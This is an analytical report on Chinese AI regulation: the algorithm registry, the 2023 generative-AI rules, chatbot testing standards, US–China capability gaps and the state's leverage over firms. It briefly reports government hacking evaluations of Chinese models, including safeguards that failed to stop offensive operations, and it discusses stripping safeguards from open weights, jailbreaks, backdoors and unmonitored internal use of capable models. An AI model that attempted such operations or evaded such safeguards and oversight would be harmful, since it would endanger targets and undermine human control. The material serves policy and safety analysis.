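# Does Chinese party-state control slow its AI firms down or speed them up?

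## What would it mean for the state to be a brake or an accelerator?

Nearly all of the world's most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China. The Chinese companies work under the party-state, the single system of rule formed by the Chinese Communist Party and the government it directs. Its officials keep a register of algorithms that can influence the public, test chatbots before companies may offer them, limit where some AI researchers may travel and can undo the sale of a company. The party-state also treats AI as a national priority, puts public money into it and wants China to make chips and models without depending on foreign suppliers, a policy called self-reliance.

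Some observers expect party-state control to make Chinese AI easier to slow down than American AI, because Chinese officials can stop a company with one order, while American officials may first have to win a lawsuit or a vote in Congress. Others expect China's leaders to push their companies harder than investors would, because they fear unrest at home and dependence on a foreign rival.

Many American arguments about AI depend on the answer. In *How China Thinks About AI*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) describes one he often hears in conversations about AI safety. The argument is that the United States must slow down before someone there builds a machine that escapes human control, but the country can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so the United States can't. The claim that China won't slow down is a prediction about the party-state, and Thompson notes that many people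 who defend American strategy this way begin by saying they aren't experts on China.

### Why speed matters

Developers train an AI model on data rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so they have to find out what it does, partly by testing it and partly by watching people use it. Some faults appear only when a tester tries something unusual or when the model gets a long task and real tools, and tracing and repairing them takes time. Competition leaves less time for this work, because a company that delays a model for three months of testing gives its rivals three months to gain on it.

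The release of Kimi K3 shows how short the interval can be. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, by 27 July. Once a lab publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it. Two government bodies that test AI models, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published joint results on 23 July, four days before the planned date. The results covered only hacking ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can patch such a gap later or withdraw the model. It can do neither after publishing the weights, because users can strip out the safeguards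 and run copies where nobody monitors them, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains.

Dario Amodei, who heads the American lab Anthropic, has applied the same logic to countries. He wants pacing, or deliberately slowing the development of frontier models (those at or near the highest general capability so far) so that safety work can keep up. But he argues that American labs can slow down only by as much as their lead over projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the research organisation GovAI, quotes him in the newsletter ChinaTalk and says she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. None of them seemed to have a clear answer.

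### Content, release and development

"Restraint" covers at least three different things, and arguments about China often slide from one to another.

Content restraint means limits on what a model may say or show to the public. For example, a chatbot must decline questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. Release restraint means limits on offering a model, publishing its weights or transferring it abroad. A lab might be allowed to sell access at home but not to post the weights for foreigners to download. Development restraint means limits on training a more capable model or using it inside the firm. A lab might have to stop a training run at a set amount of computing power, or keep an unreleased model from writing the code for its successor.

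A state can police content closely and place no limit on development. China's early AI rules suggest this. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how, from 2020 to 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to protect the party's control of information, and paid little attention to the safety concerns then growing in the West. Those rules created the algorithm registry, which the CAC later adapted for generative AI, the subject of its Interim Measures of July 2023.

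This report does not count strict content rules as a partial safety measure, because the danger that most worries advocates of pacing is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and that depends on what a system can do. A model that avoids politics may be as good at hacking or at AI research as one that does not. Political restrictions also don't guarantee that a model will be careful with other dangerous subjects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a leading open-weight model from Z.ai, a Beijing company. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that called for a working exploit (a program that uses a software flaw to break in). It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results don't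 reflect any further filters that Z.ai may apply to its service inside China.

The three kinds do affect one another. A lab that is not allowed to release a model earns nothing from it and has less to spend on the next one, and a content review that takes months delays a release. These are side effects, though, and their size is an empirical question.

### What a push consists of

Acceleration has parts too: money, chips, political priority and the fear of falling behind.

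Officials provided money early, setting up an average of 238 new government venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, according to Singer and Sheehan. The 2017 national AI plan directed this existing system towards AI. China's share of worldwide equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11 percent in 2016 to 48 percent in 2017, when the American share was 38 percent, though private and foreign investors supplied much of China's funding. The state can also help with chips, through subsidies for domestic manufacturers or influence over who gets scarce processors. This help matters more because American export controls have left Chinese labs short of the best processors.

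Beijing's enthusiasm for AI is weak evidence that it speeds up the development of frontier models. The 2017 plan set the goal of global leadership in AI by 2030, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Thompson that AI is now by a wide margin the technology Beijing cares about most. But he also said that Xi Jinping sees AI as a tool for improving many industries, hence the name of the main recent policy, "AI+", as in AI plus manufacturing. A campaign to put existing models into factories can absorb a lot of money and attention without leading anyone to train a more capable one.

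Officials show their fear of falling behind most clearly when they loosen their own controls. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when China's economy was in serious trouble. The CAC's draft rules of April 2023 asked developers to guarantee that all their training data was true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars and companies objected, and the CAC softened the rules in the July version.

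The state is an accelerator only if labs train more capable models sooner than they would have if left alone, and a brake only if they do so later. Chinese labs have their own reasons to hurry. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics pointed out to Thompson that DeepSeek and Moonshot both say their goal is artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can do what human experts do across fields. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a stock-market value of about $65 billion by July 2026, according to CAISI. Shareholders who pay that much relative to revenue expect better models, regardless of what Beijing wants.

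### Ministries, provinces and labs

Several bodies share authority over AI, and their relative influence has changed. The Ministry of Science and Technology led the 2017 plan, when the CAC had only a marginal role. The CAC, originally an internet and content regulator, became the dominant body during the crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020, and it still leads on AI services. After ChatGPT's release, the party gave a larger role to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, which Singer and Sheehan describe as responsible for aligning innovation policy with national development goals. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees manufacturing and telecommunications. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) controls technology exports, so it matters when a model, company or technique might leave the country.

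The CAC is therefore the natural body to restrain content and releases inside China, and MOFCOM to restrain releases at the border. None of these bodies exists to limit how capable a model may become, though some have powers they could use to do so.

Provincial and city governments mostly act as accelerators. After 2017 they wrote their own AI strategies, built research parks and competed for companies with subsidies. They have less room to forbid things. *China's AI Policies*, a draft survey by Jernite, Chen and colleagues that runs to May 2026, points out that national law overrides any local rule that contradicts it.

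The six labs that matter most here are commercial firms, unlike the state enterprises that run China's oil industry. Three trade on a stock exchange, and the other three were unlisted at the end of June 2026.

| Lab | Other business | Models | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud computing | Qwen | Listed in New York and Hong Kong |
| Tencent | WeChat, games | Hunyuan | Listed in Hong Kong |
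| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | None of note | GLM | Listed in Hong Kong since 8 January 2026 |
| ByteDance | Douyin and other apps | Doubao | Unlisted |
| DeepSeek | None of note | R1, V4 | Unlisted |
| Moonshot AI | None of note | Kimi | Unlisted |

There are many developers beyond these six. Jernite and colleagues counted the organisations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters (the individual learned numbers) on the sharing site Hugging Face since the start of 2025, and found 15 in China and four in the United States. The count leaves out American companies that keep their largest models private, so it doesn't show which country is ahead. It does show that Chinese officials who wanted to limit development would have to watch many firms, rather than two or three.

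### How far behind the American frontier?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many standard tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of the index from 2023 to December 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in late September 2025, scored 145.3. That falls between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025 (144.0), and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 (146.8), so Alibaba reached that level five or six months after the American companies. This estimate is loose because the margin of error on Qwen3-Max's score runs from 139.8 to 153.2. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier gains about 14 points a year, so that range covers nearly a year of progress.

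The closest figure for 2026 comes from Epoch AI, which finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. This is a fair stand-in for the gap between Chinese and American models because Chinese labs make many of the strongest open-weight models, but Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed and some American firms publish theirs. The same analysis puts the average gap at eight index points, which would be almost seven months at 14 points of progress a year, so the four-month figure looks uncertain.

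The UK institute, AISI, measures a narrower ability, carrying out cyberattacks. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched American models four months older. On the network, it got as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI puts the gap at four to seven months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns against applying these results to other abilities, and it does not claim that open models will soon match the large jump in hacking skill that two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

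Kimi K3's release prompted headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 ranked first in website coding on a leaderboard based on human preferences. But on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it scored about 39 percent, while some American models scored close to 90, as The Decoder reported from Epoch's data. The joint government test by UK AISI and CAISI found a similar gap in hacking. In a 32-step network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 attempts to build an exploit, it never gained full control of the target program, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average. K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten tries, so it is not harmless.

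Broader government tests show larger gaps than the hacking tasks do. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind on nine benchmarks (standard tests) in five fields. Two of the benchmarks used questions that developers could not have trained on, which matters because public tests tend to overstate a model's ability. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, two of Anthropic's strongest models at the time, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private coding test.

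A benchmark result from October 2026 seems to contradict all this. Bloomberg Intelligence found the best Chinese model only 3 percent behind the best American one on LiveBench, another public benchmark, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 and 83.4. But a percentage gap on one test cannot be converted into months without knowing how fast the top score rises, and only three of the 15 leading models were Chinese.

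By late November the gap between American and Chinese models looked wider again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, which lowered Chinese models' scores somewhat. The article also cites an Epoch comparison that puts Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and its journalist estimates that the overall gap could reach nine months. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for general capability at the end of 2026. The gap in hacking skill has been harder to estimate since the American jump in April.

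We can't tell from a lag of this size whether the party-state is slowing its labs down or speeding them up. Political control could be causing the lag, or the lag could be what remains after a strenuous state effort to overcome a shortage of chips. Qian names advanced chips and memory as the binding constraint, and notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. The lag may also depend on what American labs do. American companies accuse Chinese labs of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Several of the labs deny it, and Jernite and colleagues think the accusation is overblown. If it is largely true, an American slowdown would slow the Chinese labs too, whatever Beijing decided.

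### Three possible answers

If the party-state is a brake, Chinese labs reach a given capability later than they would under looser control, either because officials order them to slow down or because rules and fear of punishment use up time and talent. Evidence of this would be training runs that labs cut short or delayed under official pressure, or capable models that they did not release.

If the state is an accelerator, public money, chip supply and political urgency help firms build frontier models sooner, and officials loosen rules that get in the way, as they did with the 2023 draft. Showing this would take many more such cases, and they would have to involve training stronger models, since the state could subsidize AI in factories for years without advancing the frontier.

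The remaining possibility is that the state controls content tightly, release selectively, and development loosely or not at all. This mixture may also change over time. Singer and Sheehan argue that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically weak and reasserts control when it feels strong. If control varies in these ways, the claim that China won't slow down is too general to be right or wrong. A government might hold back a chatbot over a political answer, or forbid the export of a model, while the lab that built it trains the next one at full speed.

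## What do the algorithm registry and the generative-AI rules require?

China has no general AI law yet, so its companies work under narrower regulations. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes how the CAC wrote these one at a time in response to particular problems. Three matter most for AI models: the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, the rules on deepfakes that took effect in January 2023, and the Interim Measures of July 2023 on chatbots and other generative AI. Technical standards set the details, such as how many questions a chatbot must be tested on and how many it may fail. Almost all of these duties start when a company offers a service to the public, so a lab that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house has far fewer.

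### The algorithm registry

Recommendation algorithms decide which videos, news stories and products each user sees. By 2022 many people in China were unhappy that shopping sites charged customers different prices for the same product and that delivery apps exploited couriers. Asia Society cites this discontent as a reason for the rules. The party also worried that personalised feeds would push aside the stories it had chosen for the public.

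Both concerns shaped the text, which Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) translated as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. Platforms must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and they may not charge shoppers unreasonably different prices based on their habits. They must also fill front pages and trending lists with information that fits "mainstream value orientations", which in practice means the party's view of events.

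The registry covers only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which can sway what the public thinks or bring people together to act. Within 10 working days of starting the service, the company must file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and its own assessment of the algorithm. The national or local CAC office then has 30 working days to reply. If the papers are complete, the office must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry, and the company must display the number on its website or app.

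The registry works more like a notification than a licence, because companies file after the service is already running. Officials can later assess the algorithm's security and order the company to fix problems by a deadline. If the company refuses, and no other law sets a penalty, they can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The fine would be trivial for ByteDance, but a suspension could badly damage a news or video app.

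The 2022 definition of a recommendation algorithm includes algorithms that generate content, so chatbots could be added to the registry without changing the law. Asia Society's review of 2023 found that 85 percent of new entries before April were for personalised recommendation, search or filtering. After that, the number of generative algorithms grew more than tenfold, and 16 of them were Chinese companies' large language models, the kind of model that runs chatbots.

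### The deepfake rules

Chinese officials use the term "deep synthesis" for deepfakes and similar material, including text, sound, images, video and virtual scenes. The January 2023 rules followed a wave of fake images that had helped fraudsters. According to Asia Society, service providers must label synthetic material and are responsible for protecting any personal information in their training data. Singer and Sheehan add that deepfake services must register users under their real names.

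These rules were the first to cover model training, but only to protect people whose data a company might use. They were a poor fit for ChatGPT, which came out about six weeks before they took effect and could write essays and answer questions on almost anything.

### How the Interim Measures changed between April and July 2023

The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and accepted comments until 10 May. Scholars held roundtables and wrote articles that proposed specific changes. Singer and Sheehan report that large technology companies quietly lobbied for similar changes, including the search company Baidu, which had opened its Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft. Sun and Zeng point out in *Unveiling China’s Generative AI Regulation* that industry participants and legal experts also made public statements.

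The final text came out on 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Seven government bodies issued it jointly, including the CAC, the NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The table compares the draft, as translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the final version, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

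| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public | Services to the public in mainland China |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Answers | Must be "true and accurate" | Provider must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
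| Forbidden answers | Filter, and retrain or otherwise fix the model within three months | Stop and correct promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
| Security assessment | Every public service, before launch | Services that can sway opinion or mobilise people |
| Penalty where other laws set none | Warnings, suspension, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings, orders to correct, and suspension |

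The three-month deadline would have been expensive because, according to Asia Society, companies would have had to adjust their models outside the normal development cycle and keep supporting older versions. The final text also added an article that encourages companies to share computing power and promises more public data for training.

Officials conceded little on politics. The final text still requires generated content to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and forbids inciting subversion or separatism. It still counts access through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model, as a service. It also lets the CAC have other agencies block foreign services that break the rules. Inspectors can ask a provider to explain where its training data came from and how its algorithms work.

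The most important change for the speed of AI development was to the rules' scope. Article 2 of the final text exempts companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop and use generative AI but have not offered it to the mainland public. The draft had no such exemption, though it's unclear whether the CAC ever meant to regulate pure research. The English translation of the draft lists "research, development, and use" separately from public services, but the Chinese sentence can also mean companies that develop products in order to serve the public. The exemption removed that ambiguity in the labs' favour.

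### Two filings with similar names

The Chinese word *bei'an* refers to both an entry in the algorithm registry and the review a public chatbot must pass before release. Many English accounts describe the two as one procedure. Asia Society, for example, writes that public services must undergo a security review and register their algorithms with the CAC, but doesn't describe a separate filing for generative AI.

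The two filings are easy to confuse because the Interim Measures mention only one. Article 17 requires services that can sway opinion to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and to file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. The draft Measures took the security assessment from 2018 rules on internet services that can influence opinion, according to Inside Privacy's *China Proposes Draft Measures to Regulate Generative AI*. The generative-AI filing grew out of this assessment, and most of its content comes from technical standards.

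| | Algorithm registry | Generative-AI filing |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recommendation, ranking, search, dispatch and generative algorithms that can influence the public | Public chatbots, image generators and similar services that can influence the public |
| Timing | Within 10 working days after launch | Before launch |
| What the company submits | Basic facts and its own assessment of the algorithm | Evidence on training data, test results and safeguards |
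| What officials decide | Whether the papers are complete | Whether the service is safe enough to open |
| Deadline for officials | 30 working days | None in the Interim Measures |

To file a generative-AI model, a company first tests it or pays an outside evaluator to do so. It then applies through the CAC's office in its province, which reviews the application before the national CAC makes the final decision. Article 17 sets no deadline, so a company can't plan a launch date as confidently as it could with the registry's 30-day deadline. It also has to leave time to fix the model if the provincial reviewers find problems.

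Officials can use this filing to keep a chatbot off the market. Their reasons depend on what the tests measure.

### What the tests measure

The tests come from a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, issued jointly by the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the national standards body. Its Chinese text is SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025), or roughly "basic security requirements for generative AI services". The final version appeared on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the standard to TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024. TC260 is the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards.

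Companies that must pass the test helped write it. The listed drafting organisations include Alibaba's and Huawei's cloud businesses, Baidu, DeepSeek and the Shanghai AI lab MiniMax, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

The letters GB/T mark a recommended standard, while GB alone marks a mandatory one. But a company that ignored this GB/T standard would probably have trouble with its filing application, because the standard's introduction lists supporting the filing system as one of its purposes.

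An annex lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight are breaches of core socialist values, including subversion, damage to the national image, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination. Five are commercial offences such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two, badly wrong answers and unhelpful ones, apply when a company uses AI for sensitive work such as medicine or finance.

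The checks start with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, a company must sample it. If more than 5 percent of the sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information, the company may not use the source. After collecting the data, it must sample again with the same limit, then filter everything that remains. If it uses foreign data, it must "reasonably" combine it with Chinese data, though the standard gives no ratio.

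Under the standard, a company should also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords for screening, including at least 200 for each of the eight political and social risks and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination. The company should update the list every week.

The assessor then checks the data and the finished model against these minimums:

| Check | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
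| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10 percent of each type | At least 98 percent acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90 percent acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90 percent acceptable |
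| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5 percent |

The last two rows test for both too few refusals and too many. The model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that call for a refusal, and no more than 15 of 300 ordinary questions. The ordinary questions have to cover subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and revolutionary heroes. A chatbot that refused everything about politics would therefore fail, so the developer has to do the harder work of training the model to tell acceptable questions about history from unacceptable ones.

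The standard's 90 percent threshold applies to raw output, before any filter removes bad answers. So a company can't rely only on a filter in its app and has to change the model itself. The content rules therefore affect training, even though officials review the model only before release.

Only some of these numbers are requirements. The 90 percent threshold and the 5 percent limit on bad data sources are in the main text. The sample sizes, question bank sizes and two refusal percentages are in an annex labeled informative, which means its method is for reference and an assessor could use a different one and still comply.

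A model can also pass despite poor answers on a particular political risk. The question bank must include at least 50 questions on each one. If a bank of 2,000 has only the minimum 50 on inciting subversion, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them. A model could answer all 25 badly and lose only 2.5 points of its overall score. Officials who noticed would almost certainly reject the model, but the threshold alone would not rule it out.

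The standard also tells companies to use safety questions to improve the model and then retest it, but it does not require them to keep the training questions separate from those in the final assessment. A lab that trains on similar questions could get a higher score than its chatbot's behavior with real users would justify. CSET says it is unclear how far the more stringent measures can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies and how quickly they release new versions.

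For a reader concerned with dangerous capabilities, the main weakness of the 31 risks is that none covers a model's ability to break into computer networks, help someone make a biological weapon or escape human control. Some dangerous answers would count under wider headings, such as content that the law forbids or harm to people's health. But an assessor who follows the annex checks individual answers for forbidden content and, unlike AISI, doesn't measure whether a model can carry out a long network attack. Beijing deals with broader risks in other documents, such as the AI Safety Governance Framework. CNNIC's *生成式人工智能应用发展报告（2025）* (2025), a report by China's internet information centre, lists the framework and the Interim Measures among the foundations of AI governance.

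A companion standard, SAMR's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能预训练和优化训练数据安全规范* (2025), covers only how data is collected, prepared and used for pre-training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, and for later fine-tuning. CSET, which translated an earlier draft as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, pointed out that the draft's idea of safety includes removing criticism of Communist Party rule. These rules apply earlier in development than the chatbot tests do. They restrict which data a lab may use but don't limit how large or capable its model may become.

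### Labels, human-like services and enforcement in 2026

A mandatory standard, SAMR's *网络安全技术 人工智能生成合成内容标识方法* (2025), made the labelling duty from the deepfake rules more precise when it took effect on 1 September 2025. It describes explicit labels, which users can see or hear, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data. An AI-generated video might carry a line of text on the screen and a hidden record that software can read after someone reposts the clip.

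Labelling and new sector-specific rules drove tougher enforcement in 2026, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026). Rules on human-like services, in which AI imitates a person in conversation, took effect on 15 July. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to disable custom human-like agents as the date approached. This is strong evidence that the rules can change what large companies offer, because both firms acted before officials could punish them under the new rules. It does not show whether either company slowed the training of its next model.

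The number of new rules is a poor measure of how much Beijing restrains AI. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that in September 2026 CNNIC counted about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. But it also praises guidelines from the education, commerce and health authorities on how to use more AI in their sectors, so some of the 20 may help companies rather than hold them back. China Daily is a state newspaper, so its favourable quotations from industry deserve some caution. One is from Shen Juncheng of MiniMax, who says the policy environment encourages technical progress, and whose name also appears among the drafters of the chatbot standard.

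In July 2026 a research centre under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also began recruiting companies and experts to build a new safety benchmark for AI models. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the 2025 standard. The centre will add automated stress tests and check for leaked data and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Testing against determined attackers would improve on a fixed list of questions. The six areas Chen lists, from content safety to privacy, still don't include hacking ability or loss of control.

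### One model, in public and inside the lab

Suppose a lab in Beijing wants to offer a language model it trained as a free chatbot. It must first sample and filter its data, build question banks, test the model and apply to the Beijing office of the CAC. After approval, it can open the chatbot to the public, and it must file the algorithm with the registry within 10 working days of the launch. It must also screen what users type, assign staff to monitor the service and give the public a way to complain. Any important update to the model requires another safety assessment.

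A year later the lab closes the chatbot but keeps running the same model on its own servers to write code and design experiments for the next model. The lab has 20 working days to cancel its registry entry. After that, most of its duties under the AI rules no longer apply.

| Duty | Public chatbot | Same model, used only in the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Generative-AI filing and its tests | Yes | No |
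| Algorithm registry entry | Yes | No, once the lab has cancelled it |
| Screening of users' messages | Yes | No |
| Complaints channel for the public | Yes | No |
| New safety assessment after an important update | Yes | No |
| Laws on personal information and data security | Yes | Yes |

The model is just as capable as before, and it may become more dangerous because the lab can give it more computing power, better tools and access to its own code. The Interim Measures don't require the lab to tell anyone.

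The Interim Measures do not cover work inside the lab, even though the lab once offered a service to the public, because the first sentence of Article 2 limits them to the use of AI to provide services to the public. Someone could argue that the lab stays covered because the exemption is for organisations that have not offered such a service, but the first sentence already excludes the lab's internal work.

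Other arrangements are harder to classify. If the lab sold access to the model through an API, it would be providing a service under Article 22, but the Measures would apply only if that service reached the mainland public. Publishing the weights is harder still, because it is unclear from the text whether a lab that does so without running a chatbot is providing a service. Asia Society notes that the Interim Measures don't distinguish companies that publish open models from those that sell access, and give no specific guidance to the former.

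The rules affect a lab even before it releases anything, if it expects to release something later. A lab that trained on unfiltered data would have trouble showing the required records when it applied for the filing, and might have to retrain part of the model. It therefore has good reason to filter from the start, even if filtering takes time and removes useful data. A lab doesn't face the same pressure with a model it never intends to offer to the public. If a lab wanted to use AI mainly to speed up its own research, the exemption would cover its most important work.

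### The AI law and the NDRC's standards

A proposed AI law could change this. In June 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to send a draft of the law to the national legislature. Asia Society's sources thought the first draft might not appear until late 2024. The law was still pending in late 2026. That September, Zheng Ning, a law scholar at the Communication University of China, told China Daily that China needed clearer rules on the responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users.

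The most detailed proposal for what such a law might contain is a model law written by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research body. It has no legal force, but Asia Society thought it could become an important input because officials respect the academy. The model law would create a state body to regulate AI and require licences for high-risk applications on a "negative list". Possible harm to national security and the public interest is among the factors for deciding what goes on the list.

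A licence for applications would not cover training. A company might need permission to use AI in a hospital but not to train a much larger model. Legislators could add training runs above a certain size to the list of activities that need a licence, and the licensing body could then restrain development. But that would reverse officials' July 2023 decision to exempt research from the Interim Measures.

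Standards can cover every stage of a model's life without making any lab train a less capable model or train it later. In November 2026 an NDRC official described AI safety standards that would run from development to deployment. These plans sound as if they go further than the existing rules because development, taken literally, includes training, but the 2025 standard already has a section on training. The duties there are to make safe output a main criterion for judging the model, to audit code for security flaws and to look for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

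The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the uncertainty because it can mean either safety or security. CSET's translators had to choose between the two throughout the 2025 standard. In Chinese rules, the word often covers the removal of politically unacceptable content. English-speaking readers may therefore assume that the "safety standards" Beijing is writing for AI development involve tests for hacking ability or loss of control, when they could equally be about data filters.

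The NDRC's standards would restrain development only if they applied to unreleased models and labs tested those models for dangerous abilities during training. Officials would also need the authority to make a lab stop when a test went badly, which a recommended standard would not give them on its own. The strongest penalty of that kind under the Interim Measures is an order to suspend a service, and a model in training isn't a service yet.

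## Can the party-state stop its technology firms, and at what cost?

Chinese officials often act against companies without a law written for the purpose. They can call in a founder, put a state representative on a board, forbid a sale or keep an executive in the country. The Interim Measures' exemption for in-house research doesn't protect a lab from these actions, which officials can take whether or not a company offers a chatbot to the public.

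### Summonses, party committees and state shares

Regulators often begin with an interview, or *yuetan*, in which they summon a company's managers and tell them what is wrong and what should change. They need no court order, and a company can rarely ignore them safely, because they also issue licences and open formal investigations. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, cites a Nikkei Asia report that in February 2023, two months before the CAC published its draft rules on generative AI, officials told Tencent and Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant Group, not to offer ChatGPT through their apps. Officials sometimes announce interviews to warn other firms, but otherwise the public learns of them only through leaks, so nobody outside the government knows how many there are.

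Party committees are common but hard to study. The party's constitution calls for a party organisation in any workplace with at least three full members, and company law requires firms to accommodate its activities. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all have one. In a state enterprise, the committee discusses major decisions before managers take them. In a private firm, its formal job is only to see that the company obeys the law and follows party policy, and to organise the party members on staff. Committees rarely publish what they discuss, so outsiders would probably not know if one had ever persuaded a lab to change its research plans.

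State shares are easier to trace, because company records list shareholders and directors. Singer and Sheehan mention that state entities took board seats at some technology companies during the crackdown that began in 2020. In the best-known example, a state-backed investor bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary in 2021 and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Such a small stake has little financial value, but the director sees the subsidiary's documents and can object to decisions internally.

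The state can also invest for ordinary reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, one of Beijing's main vehicles for backing the industry, joined Tencent and the battery maker CATL in DeepSeek's first fundraising, a record for a first round by a Chinese technology company. By July 2026 DeepSeek wanted more money, partly to buy computing capacity. A shareholding doesn't by itself give the fund a board seat, but it does give part of the state a financial interest in DeepSeek's next model, which is in tension with the state's role as the body that would stop it.

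### The campaign of 2020–22

The best evidence of what these powers can do comes from the years before ChatGPT, when the party-state turned on its largest internet companies.

| Target | What officials did | Date | Money involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Group | Halted its stock-market listing two days before trading | 3 November 2020 | Share sale of about $34 billion |
| Alibaba | Fined it for monopolistic practices | 10 April 2021 | $2.8 billion |
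| Didi, a ride-hailing company | Opened a cybersecurity investigation two days after it listed in New York | 2 July 2021 | Listing raised about $4.4 billion; fine of $1.2 billion a year later |
| For-profit tutoring | Barred companies from making a profit by teaching school subjects | 24 July 2021 | Industry worth tens of billions of dollars |

Regulators moved fastest against Ant. On 24 October 2020 Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and controlled Ant, criticised financial regulators in a speech in Shanghai. On 2 November the central bank and three other regulators summoned him, and the next day the Shanghai exchange suspended Ant's share sale, which would have been the largest in history. Zhang contrasts the pace of the whole campaign with that of American and European regulators, who often have to wait for legislatures and courts.

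Didi had already sold its shares when the CAC acted, so officials couldn't prevent the listing. They punished the company by ordering app stores to remove its app. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022, less than a year after joining.

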